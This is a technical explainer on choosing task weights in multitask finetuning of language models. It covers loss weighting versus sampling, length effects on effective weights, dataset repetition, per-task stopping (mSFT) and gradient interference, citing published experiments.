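# Choosing task weights in multitask finetuning of language models

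## What is a task weight, and what does it change in training?

Multitask finetuning further trains a language model on several kinds of examples at once, such as refusals of dangerous requests, worked mathematics, computer code and ordinary conversation. A task weight is the share of influence that one kind of example has on the training run. Developers set task weights whenever they combine datasets, even if they don't think about it, because even simply merging them gives each kind a share. The weights affect what the finished model does well and which requests it refuses.

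### From a pretrained model to a finetuned one

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of general text. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to help with a crime. Developers then finetune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach it that behaviour.

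Both stages repeat the same loop. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise for a slight increase in each parameter. It moves every parameter a small distance against the gradient, with the learning rate setting how far.

In supervised finetuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a response that the developers want the model to reproduce. The loss on one response token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. The standard objective, as *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sets it out, is the plain average of these losses over all supervised tokens:

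$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, $y_t$ for the response token at position t, and N for the number of supervised tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two responses to each prompt, a preferred one ($y^+$) and a rejected one ($y^-$). It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting point. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open finetuning recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, give the objective, which for one pair amounts to the loss

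$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that the developer picks. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the effect token by token: the gradient pushes up the probability of each token in the preferred response, pushes down each token in the rejected one, and leaves the prompt alone.

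To check progress, developers hold back some examples of each task and measure the model's loss on them, called the validation loss. Papers often report the exponential of this loss, called perplexity. A loss of 0.69 per token is a perplexity of about 2, which is the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

### The weighted objective

Suppose there are T tasks, and let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the loss on task t. Monzón Maldonado, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How to Weight Multitask Finetuning?*, write the quantity to minimise as

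$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,\ell_t(\theta),\qquad \alpha_t>0,$$

and generally assume that the weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\nabla\ell_t(\theta).$$

Raising the α for safety makes the safety part of every step larger. It can also change which way a parameter moves. Suppose the safety loss alone would raise a parameter by 2 units and the code loss alone would lower it by 1. With weights of 0.5 each, the parameter rises by 0.5. With 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for code, it falls by 0.4. The weights matter much less where both losses would produce the same change.

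The balance between tasks depends only on the ratios between their weights. Doubling every α has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel even that by rescaling their steps. Giving safety a larger share therefore leaves a smaller share for other tasks. The same is true of a data budget, where a fixed number of tokens or examples is divided among the tasks.

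A task's training weight is also different from its importance. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) score a model by summing its validation losses on all domains, counted equally, and then look for the shares of training data that minimize the total. Those shares need not be equal. A domain where more data barely lowers the loss may warrant a smaller share, however much the developer cares about it.

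### Three ways to apply a weight

For example, a developer might have a pool of 100,000 examples of similar length, 5,000 of them about safety, and want safety to have a weight of 20%.

One way to give safety examples a weight of one fifth is to use loss coefficients, which leave the data alone but multiply the loss on each safety example by 4 and the loss on every other example by about 0.84. Another is to set a sampling probability so that the program draws a safety example one time in five. The developer can also change the dataset before training. Including each of the 5,000 safety examples 4.75 times on average gives 23,750 of them against 95,000 others. Discarding 75,000 of the others gives the same shares. Writing new safety examples could do so too, but it costs money.

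Loss coefficients and sampling probabilities can produce the same expected gradient. Let $q_t$ be task t's natural share of the pool, $p_t$ the share the developer wants, and $g_t$ the task's average gradient. If the program draws examples uniformly and multiplies the losses by coefficients $w_t$, the expected gradient is $\sum_t q_t w_t g_t$. If it draws task t with probability $p_t$ and uses no coefficients, the expected gradient is $\sum_t p_t g_t$. The two are equal when $w_t = p_t/q_t$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Upsample or Upweight?* and note that earlier work had assumed it.

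A real training step uses only one batch, though, and within a single batch the two methods differ. If 16 examples are drawn uniformly from the pool above, there is a 44% chance that none of them concerns safety. Under loss weighting, any safety example that is drawn has its loss multiplied by 4. If safety examples are instead sampled at a rate of one in five, the chance of a batch without any is under 3%, and every example has the same weight. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient under loss weighting is at least as large as under sampling. They also trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones, and measured a variance in gradient size of 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling reached low validation loss sooner, although both methods eventually reached the same loss. An, Ying and Zhu (2020),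 in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, had already reported the same pattern in regression and classification. The English–Czech dataset was more than 90 times as large as the English–Romanian one, and the difference in variance shrinks as a mixture becomes more even.

Small loss coefficients also waste computation, because processing an example takes the same amount of it whether the coefficient is 1 or 0.01. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a batch holds equal numbers of examples from every task but one task has all the weight. The examples from the other tasks take just as much computation but have no effect on the model.

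However, sampling often from a small dataset repeats the same examples, and the model can start to memorise them. In the translation experiments, the model overfit to heavily sampled Romanian before it had finished learning French. Loss weighting was less prone to this, but neither method can make 5,000 safety examples as varied as 20,000.

### Nominal and effective weights

A task's nominal weight is the share a developer assigns to it in a configuration file. Its effective weight is the share of the parameter update that comes from that task. The two can differ widely, most often because response lengths vary between tasks.

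Suppose half the examples in a mixture are refusals of 40 tokens and half are code answers of 800 tokens. Each task makes up 50% of the examples. If the program sums the loss over tokens, refusals supply 40 of every 840 terms, or 4.8%. If the program first averages the loss within each example and then averages across examples, refusals again have a 50% share.

Many programs average the loss over the tokens in each batch, so how much an example counts depends on which other examples share its batch. A refusal's loss is divided by more tokens when the batch also contains long code answers than when it contains only refusals.

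| How the program combines token losses | Refusals' share |
|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 4.8% |
| Average within each example | 50% |
| Average within random batches of 2 examples | 27% |
| Average within random batches of 4 examples | 12% |
| Average within random batches of 8 examples | 6.5% |

Lambert and colleagues ran into this problem while building Tülu 3. When a batch is too big for memory, training software can process it in parts and add up the gradients before taking a step, which is called gradient accumulation. Averaging the loss over the pooled batch counts every token equally, whereas averaging each example separately before combining them counts every example equally. So a setting that engineers adjust to save memory was also changing the weights. Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the token losses instead of averaging them. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) confirms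 that Open-Instruct, the code behind Tülu 3, sums by default, and defends the choice as "length-equitable". But summing is equitable only between tokens, and in the example above it gives a code answer twenty times the weight of a refusal.

*Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) reports an experiment with speech models in which much of the apparent benefit of grouping examples differently into batches came from a change in the weights. The new grouping, used during the first pass through the data, lowered perplexity by 0.175 when the loss was averaged within each batch, so that the divisor varied between batches. When the researchers used a fixed divisor with the same batches, perplexity was 0.024 higher with the new grouping, a difference that was not statistically significant.

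In real training data, a task's share of the examples can be much larger than its share of the response tokens. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small document-reading model from Alibaba, trained on five task families with roughly equal numbers of examples. General text recognition made up 22.8% of the examples but only 5.2% of the response tokens, and extracting fields from forms made up 16.1% and 2.5%. The team trained one copy of the model with each kind of averaging, found that per-example averaging did better on the tasks with short responses, and merged the two copies.

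*Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports a similar problem. A single stage of SFT caused a marked decline on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. NVIDIA kept per-token averaging of the loss for a first stage, to build up reasoning, and added a second stage that averages the loss within each conversation. Performance on those tasks recovered, but the second stage also added new long-context data, so the change in averaging may not explain the whole recovery.

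Averaging by example has the drawback of encouraging brevity, according to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which uses a compromise based on the square root of the length. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) puts all these options into one formula, which weights an example with n supervised tokens in proportion to n raised to the power 1, ½ or 0. In the refusal example, the power ½ gives refusals 18% of the weight. For a model that answers questions about music, *MusTBench* (2026) averages within each example and then within each type of question, so that every type present in a batch has the same total weight.

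In DPO, each preference pair contributes one loss, but the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses can still produce larger gradients. Lambert and colleagues give a length-normalised version that divides this sum by the number of tokens. Larger datasets also get more weight when every task weight α is set to 1 in a summed DPO loss, as Corrado and colleagues point out. Dividing each task's loss by the size of its dataset makes the tasks count equally.

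A task's effective weight depends on the size of its gradients as well as its token count, because some tokens produce much larger gradients than others. In a refusal, for example, the model may learn most from the opening words, since the rest is nearly predictable from them. The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours those that score well. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled every task with equal probability and tracked the size of its gradient. The squared gradient for code was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. For simple arithmetic, it was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, as if arithmetic had a learning rate 5.7 times higher.

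Large gradients did not mark the tasks with the most left to learn, so the imbalance in gradient size may not be harmless. Arithmetic improved least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to gradient size, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Response length did not explain the imbalance, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether it also appears in SFT. Still, it is a good reason to treat a task's share of tokens as only an estimate of its effective weight.

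### When one weighting is better than another

Changing the weights usually makes a model better at one task and worse at another, so there is often no single best setting. The Pareto front is the set of models that can't get better at one task without getting worse at another. Corrado and colleagues, for example, applied DPO to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with one dataset for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Higher scores are better in both columns.

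| Model | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Harmlessness (Toxigen) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.64 | 51.60 |
| Helpfulness data only | 17.59 | 36.10 |
| Harmlessness data only | 6.66 | 100.00 |
| Both, pooled as they come | 6.90 | 99.99 |
| Both, sampled equally | 15.51 | 99.93 |

The starting model is not on the front, since equal sampling beats it in both columns. The other four are, among these five models. The strict definition is a little silly here: the pooled model keeps its place by 0.06 points of harmlessness, and most developers would gladly give that up for 8.6 points of helpfulness. The last two rows use the same data, and only the weights differ. (Whether a weighted sum of losses can reach every point on a front is a separate matter.)

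A front also depends on what the developers chose to measure. A model that declined every request would never write anything toxic. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A test with only harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, and neither can validation loss if the held-out examples contain no such borderline cases.

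Monzón Maldonado and colleagues list the main reasons good weights are hard to find. Datasets differ in size and quality, so a large or poor one can crowd out the others. Tasks also interfere, so training on one can make the model worse at another. Finally, some tasks are harder to learn, so a weight that is enough for an easy task may be too low for a hard one.

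## What goes wrong when datasets differ in size and tasks in difficulty?

Uneven dataset sizes are easier to plan for than uneven difficulty, because a developer can calculate their effect before training starts. If tasks are weighted in proportion to dataset size, the model sees little of the small datasets, but weights that favour the small datasets make it repeat the same few examples. With uneven difficulty, nobody knows how fast a model will learn a task until the model has trained on it.

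### Turning dataset sizes into weights

Let $n_i$ be the number of examples in dataset i. Size-proportional sampling draws from that dataset with probability

$$p_i=\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

A developer who pools all the data and shuffles it gets these weights by default. Equal sampling ignores size and gives each of k datasets a probability of 1/k. Temperature sampling covers the range between the two:

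$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature τ of 1, the shares are proportional to size, and as τ rises they approach equality. Capped sampling treats every dataset as if it had at most K examples:

$$p_i=\frac{\min(n_i,K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,K)}.$$

A run with B draws takes $Bp_i$ of them from dataset i, so the model trains on each of that dataset's examples $Bp_i/n_i$ times on average. Suppose three datasets have 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 examples, and the run has 100,000 draws. The table gives each dataset's share of the draws, with the number of times the model trains on each example in brackets.

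| Sampling | 90,000 examples | 9,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | 90% (1.0) | 9% (1.0) | 1% (1.0) |
| Capped at 10,000 | 50% (0.6) | 45% (5.0) | 5% (5.0) |
| Temperature 2 | 70% (0.8) | 22% (2.5) | 7% (7.4) |
| Temperature 4 | 53% (0.6) | 30% (3.3) | 17% (17) |
| Equal | 33% (0.4) | 33% (3.7) | 33% (33) |

With size-proportional sampling, the model trains on every example once, but only 1% of its training comes from the smallest dataset. Equal sampling raises that share to a third, but the model then sees each of those 1,000 examples 33 times, while nearly two thirds of the largest dataset goes unused. Temperature 2 is a compromise, though the model still goes through the smallest dataset about seven times. The cap keeps the two smaller datasets in proportion to their sizes, so the model repeats both equally often.

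The capped formula comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model. The T5 team mixed labelled tasks with a much larger collection of unlabelled text, which would have filled almost every batch without a cap. They tried caps from about 65,000 to 2.1 million examples. Most tasks had a best cap, with worse results on either side, but it differed from task to task. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, did best with the lowest cap, question answering with a cap of about a million, and English–French translation with the highest.

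The T5 team tried temperatures of 2, 4 and 8, and 2 was best on six of seven benchmarks. Equal sampling did badly, averaging 76.1 on GLUE, another set of language-understanding tests, against 81.9 at temperature 2. Repetition may not be the only reason, because equal sampling also left the model with little unlabelled text. The team also reported each task's score from the best checkpoint for that task (a copy of the model saved partway through training), which a developer who releases a single model can't do.

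Temperature sampling is still in use. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark for measurement in medical images, used it because detection has 110,000 training examples and each of two measurement tasks has 5,500. Size-proportional sampling would give detection 91% of the draws, and a temperature of 2 would reduce that to 69%.

Other teams set the shares by hand. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tried both approaches for its entry to a 2026 speech competition, according to *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026). The hand-set version gave spoken question answering 31% of the draws and speech recognition 10%, based on dataset size and how important each task seemed.

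### What repetition does to a model

On the first pass through the data, the model lowers its training loss mostly by learning patterns that hold for many examples. On later passes, it can also lower the loss by memorising individual examples, down to their wording. This leads to overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on new ones.

For example, suppose half of all good refusals open with "I can't" and the other half with "I won't". A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on the opening. If the model is then trained many times on one "I can't" refusal, it may give "I can't" a probability of 0.99 and "I won't" only 0.01. Its loss on the training example falls to 0.01, but its average loss on new refusals rises to 2.3, because half of them open with "I won't". A rise in validation loss shows that the model has become overconfident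 about wording, which may or may not make its answers worse.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports that validation loss can rise without the answers getting worse. The researchers finetuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four business tasks, one task at a time, with 5,000 examples each, in separate runs of one, two, four or eight passes over the data. Validation loss was lowest at about two passes and then rose in every case, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model overfit faster. Yet answer quality held steady or improved through all eight passes, as measured by grading criteria built with each customer. Those criteria had also shaped the training data, so they are not an independent check.

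But in about half the cases, the models got worse with each added pass at IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. In one of the steepest declines, accuracy fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight. The learning rate schedule also mattered. In a single follow-up experiment with eight passes, accuracy was 39% when the learning rate decayed during training and 15% when it stayed constant.

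O'Neill and colleagues also compared repeated examples with fresh ones. In all 12 comparisons, 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than 5,000 examples seen twice as often, for the same number of draws. The average reduction was 16%. The value of fresh data depended on the task. Tripling the number of examples, with one pass over each set, cut the loss by about 20% on a leasing task but only about 8% on a security task.

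Work on long reasoning seems to point the other way. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens, and kept the number of parameter updates fixed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 39% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples.

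Part of the explanation is that unfinished answers score nothing. The model finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. More repetition didn't always help. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in a 14-billion-parameter model. Eight passes over 2,500 long solutions gave 61.7% on a mathematics competition, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave 66.0%, but that run used larger batches and so processed eight times as many examples as the other two, which makes it hard to say how much the extra variety helped. The researchers saw pronounced overfitting mainly when they combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decayed.

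These results conflict less than they appear to. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with repetition while test scores improved. O'Neill and colleagues base their case for fresh data mostly on validation loss, because they tested the models trained on larger datasets with only 50 task examples each. The experiments also used different kinds of data. A long solution has far more tokens to learn from than a short answer, which may be why a small set of long solutions can be usefully repeated more times. None of these experiments repeated a safety dataset. The obvious danger of doing so is that the model memorises the refusals without learning what the refused requests have in common.

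Repetition can also do damage that shows only after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, finetuned copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on its own correct mathematics solutions, giving each copy the same number of updates. All solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each copy for one more epoch (one full pass) on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

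| First stage of training | Accuracy after it | Accuracy after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| The same 579 problems, a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The last row shows that the repeated text caused the harm, since the model can revisit a small set of problems safely if the solutions change. The size of the effect varied almost fivefold between runs of a harsher test, so only its direction is reliable. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

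The result depended heavily on Sheikh's training setup. The finetuning changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and the second stage continued training the same adapter. When Sheikh instead merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the extra epoch did not harm the drilled copy. Still, temperature 2 gives the smallest dataset in the worked example about eight passes, and most models go through several stages of training.

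Heavy repetition may also reduce the gains from later reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 1 to 32 passes over 100,000 examples. Scores on familiar kinds of problem levelled off at around eight passes, and reinforcement learning then improved the heavily trained models less than those trained for fewer passes.

The simplest protection is to limit the number of passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) says that the developers of Olmo 3 allowed four to seven passes over each domain in pretraining, and that the Phi-4 team reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. For finetuning on short answers, the validation losses in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest a limit of about two. In the worked example, a two-pass limit would hold the smallest dataset to 2% of the draws. To give it the 7.4% share that temperature 2 assigns, the developer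 would need about 3,700 different examples instead of 1,000. Sheikh's experiment suggests that some of the added examples could be new responses to existing prompts.

Another option is to change the temperature during training. Li and colleagues, whose translation model had overfit to Romanian, started with a temperature of 5 and switched to 1 halfway through. They tested this schedule on translation from English into eight languages and measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Compared with size-proportional sampling, the schedule raised scores by 3.1 BLEU for the smallest languages and lowered them by 0.2 for the largest. A constant temperature of 5 helped the smallest languages just as much, but its scores for the largest were 1.5 BLEU lower than the schedule's.

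### Why one stopping point doesn't suit every task

Even if every dataset were the same size, the model would reach its best performance on different tasks at different times. It may already be able to do one task from pretraining and need only to learn the answer format, while another requires a new skill. A dataset of near-identical examples also stops improving the model sooner than a varied one. Tasks with larger gradients change the model's parameters more with each example.

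A finetuning run normally stops training on all tasks at the same time. Suppose a model performs best on one task after one epoch and on another after four. If training stops after two epochs, the model has already become worse at the first task but would have kept improving at the second with more training.

*MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists how many passes developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) make over their SFT data. Most developers use the same number for every dataset. The table also includes two small reasoning datasets that Kopiczko and colleagues list.

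| Model or dataset | Passes over the SFT data | As reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 3 | Koh and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | 2 | Koh and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | Koh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 2 | Koh and colleagues |
| Magistral | 2 | Koh and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4 | 1 over code, then 3 over general data | Koh and colleagues |
| s1 | 5 | Kopiczko and colleagues |
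| LIMO | 15 | Kopiczko and colleagues |

These are second-hand figures for models from 2024 and 2025. The two groups don't quite agree, since Kopiczko and colleagues give two to three passes for DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 is the only entry that treats one kind of data differently from the rest.

To see how much performance is lost when training stops at the same point for every task, Koh and colleagues ruled out the effect of dataset size by mixing ten datasets of 1,800 examples each. The datasets covered science, medicine, common sense, reading and mathematics. Koh and colleagues finetuned six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters for ten epochs and tested them on every task each quarter of an epoch. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 performed best on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, after 1.25 epochs, and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, after 2.75.

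An early peak doesn't mean that a task is easy. Algebra word problems are hardly simpler than science questions, and this model gained only 3.5 points on the two mathematics tasks from standard SFT. It may have peaked early because the data had little to teach it. (Another measure of difficulty is excess loss, which compares the jointly trained model with a specialist trained on that task alone.)

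A simple remedy would be to find each task's peak in a first training run, then drop each dataset at its peak in a second. Koh and colleagues argue that the peaks from the first run go out of date as soon as one dataset leaves the mixture, because the remaining gradients then move the model's parameters along a different path. To check, they trained each model until the first dataset peaked, then split the run into one branch that kept all ten datasets and another that dropped the one that had peaked. The best stopping points for the other nine tasks differed between the branches by 0.91 epochs on average.

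### Dropping each dataset at its peak

The method that Koh and colleagues propose, mSFT, therefore searches for the peaks again after every drop. It works as follows:

1. Start from the pretrained model with all the datasets active.
2. Train on the active datasets for a fixed budget, which was three epochs in the main experiments, and record the accuracy on each task every quarter of an epoch. This is the roll-out.
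3. Find the checkpoint at which each active task did best, and pick the task with the earliest one.
4. Return the model to that checkpoint, discard the training that came after it, and drop that task's dataset. This is the roll-back.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining datasets. If no task peaked before the end of a roll-out, keep the latest model and continue without dropping anything.
6. When no datasets remain, choose the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy from all the rounds.

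mSFT raised average accuracy across the six models and ten tasks by 1.8 points, from 61.9% with standard SFT to 63.7%. Standard SFT was evaluated at its best checkpoint rather than after an arbitrary number of epochs.

| Model | Standard SFT | mSFT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.0% | 37.4% | 4.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43.6% | 46.3% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.1% | 65.0% | 0.9 |
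| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2% | 74.2% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 81.4% | 0.6 |

The two smallest models account for most of the average gain. For the other four, using a shared stopping point lowered performance by about 0.9 points. The best shared stopping point ranged from half an epoch for the smallest Qwen2.5 to 9.75 epochs for OLMo 2, so the customary two epochs could be far too many or far too few, depending on the model.

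Two simpler variants help to explain the gain. Dropping datasets at the peaks found in a single search, without searching again, gave 63.4%, only 0.3 points below the full method with about the same amount of compute, so it doesn't seem to matter much that the peaks move. The other variant kept every dataset and gave each task a fixed weight based on its peak, with larger weights for later peaks. It reached only 62.1%, barely better than standard SFT. In this experiment, most of the benefit apparently came from when the model stopped seeing a dataset, and little from how much of the dataset it saw in total. A single set of constant weights may therefore do little to correct for uneven learning speeds.

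The gain may be overstated, because Koh and colleagues used the same test questions to choose the stopping points and to report the scores. A checkpoint that does well on those questions partly by luck will look better than it is. Standard SFT benefits from this too, since its best checkpoint is also chosen using those questions. But mSFT also uses the scores for every decision to drop a dataset, which gives it more chances to benefit from luck. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the stopping points and another to measure accuracy.

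The tests were also small, as the published scores fit 200 questions per task. If a tenth of the answers change between two checkpoints, chance alone typically moves a score by about 2 points, enough to shift the apparent peak of a task whose accuracy has levelled off. Some of the 0.91-epoch shift may therefore be noise, and Koh and colleagues don't report how far the peaks move between runs on the same mixture. They repeated the main comparison with three random seeds on one model, and mSFT was ahead each time, by 0.87 points on average. Those runs make it less likely that the lead came from chance in training, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing checkpoints on the test questions.

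In the main experiments, mSFT used about 37% more computation than ten epochs of standard SFT. Koh and colleagues defend this by arguing that SFT is a tiny part of the cost of building a model. With a roll-out of one epoch, mSFT used less computation than standard SFT and still improved accuracy. However, that saving is relative to a ten-epoch run, and most developers in the table above stop after two epochs.

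It is also unclear how mSFT would handle datasets of different sizes. Koh and colleagues tried mixtures of 5, 10 and 15 tasks with 9,000, 18,000 and 27,000 examples in total, which is again 1,800 per task. They did gain 1.9 points when they split one medical dataset into its 21 subject categories, but those all have the same question format.

None of the ten tasks measures safety, and each of their questions has a single correct answer. Safety data needs at least two scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for avoiding over-refusal, and the two may peak at different times. If refusals of harmful requests peaked first, mSFT would drop the safety dataset early and keep training on the others. Koh and colleagues found that models usually forget a little of a task after its dataset is dropped. On a science quiz, that means a few more wrong answers, but a model that forgets some of its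 refusals may comply with dangerous requests.

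## When does training on one task help or harm another?

All the tasks in a mixture share one set of parameters, so training on one task can make the model better at another (transfer) or worse at it (interference). Which one occurs depends on the tasks, their weights, and the amount of data.

### The effect of a single step

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of task i's loss. If the training program takes one small step on task i alone, with learning rate η, the loss on task j changes by approximately

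$$\ell_j(\theta-\eta g_i)-\ell_j(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_i\cdot g_j).$$

The inner product $g_i\cdot g_j$ is the sum, over all parameters, of the products of the two gradients' entries. If it is positive, the step on task i also lowers task j's loss, which is called transfer, and if it is negative, the step raises task j's loss, which is called interference. Many papers instead report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

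In a mixture, every task contributes to the step in proportion to its weight α, and task j's loss changes by about

$$-\eta\Big(\alpha_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\,(g_i\cdot g_j)\Big).$$

The term $\alpha_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2$ comes from task j's own data and always lowers task j's loss. The loss rises only if the other tasks raise it by more than this term lowers it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety loss has gradient (1, 0), and the code loss has gradient (−0.5, 1). The inner product of the gradients is −0.5, so a step on either task alone would raise the other's loss. The table gives the effect of a step on both tasks.

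| Safety weight | Code weight | Change in safety loss | Change in code loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25η | −0.375η |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.2η | −0.9η |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7η | +0.15η |

Both losses fall when the safety weight is between about 0.33 and 0.71, which includes equal weights. Outside that range, one loss falls while the other rises. Interference still slows progress inside the range. At equal weights, the safety data alone would lower the safety loss by 0.5η, but the code data cancels half of that reduction. A task's validation loss can therefore fall even when another task is interfering with it.

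### Gradient size as a hidden weight

Suppose the code gradient points the same way but is four times as long, (−2, 4). At equal weights, the combined gradient is (−0.5, 2), and the safety loss rises by 0.5η. The step has the same direction as the one in the table with 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for code, so code's nominal weight of 50% is effectively 80%. To restore the original balance, the developer would have to reduce code's nominal weight to 20%. An optimiser such as Adam doesn't correct this, because it rescales the combined gradient and not each task's part of it.

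A fourfold difference in gradient size is realistic, since Wu and colleagues measured gaps of up to about that much between code and competition mathematics in reinforcement learning. Code also had one of the smallest gains in training reward of the four tasks. A learning rate low enough for the large-gradient tasks may be too low for the others.

The imbalance is hard to correct with a simple rule. Reinforcement learning gives each answer an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues found that larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task. The relationship did not hold between tasks, and financial questions produced much larger gradients than mathematics problems with the same advantage. Dividing each task's gradient by its length would make the gradients equal in length, but it could also amplify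 the noise from a task that the model has almost finished learning.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes another hidden weight in the same kind of training. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Suppose a developer samples two tasks equally, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second contribute no gradient. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the prompts that change the model. Giving more weight to a task the model does poorly on can therefore have much less effect than the developer intended.

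### What happened when researchers mixed tasks

*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) reports an early controlled test on the first generation of LLaMA models. Dong, Yuan and colleagues finetuned models on 110,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, 20,000 coding examples and 86,000 chatbot conversations, using each dataset alone and all three together. They then repeated this with smaller and smaller fractions of the data. They reduced every dataset by the same factor, so the task weights stayed constant. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

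| Fraction of the data | Mathematics: alone | Mathematics: mixed | Code: alone | Code: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 47.5% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| 1/4 | 43.4% | 42.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% |
| 1/16 | 35.9% | 33.0% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| 1/64 | 22.7% | 25.8% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| 1/256 | 12.7% | 14.8% | 5.5% | 11.4% |

Mixing in data from other tasks helped when a task had few examples and hurt when it had many. Dong and colleagues suggest that the variety of the other data benefits a model with few examples of the task, but that once the model has many, it gains little from that variety and the other data acts as noise.

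Part of the benefit of mixing may come from additional updates. At 1/256 of the data, the code-only model trained on 78 examples and the mixed model on 844, so the mixed model received more than ten times as many updates. The code test also has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of two to three points. With all the data, mixing lowered the 33-billion-parameter model's code score by 8 points but raised the 13-billion-parameter model's by 2.

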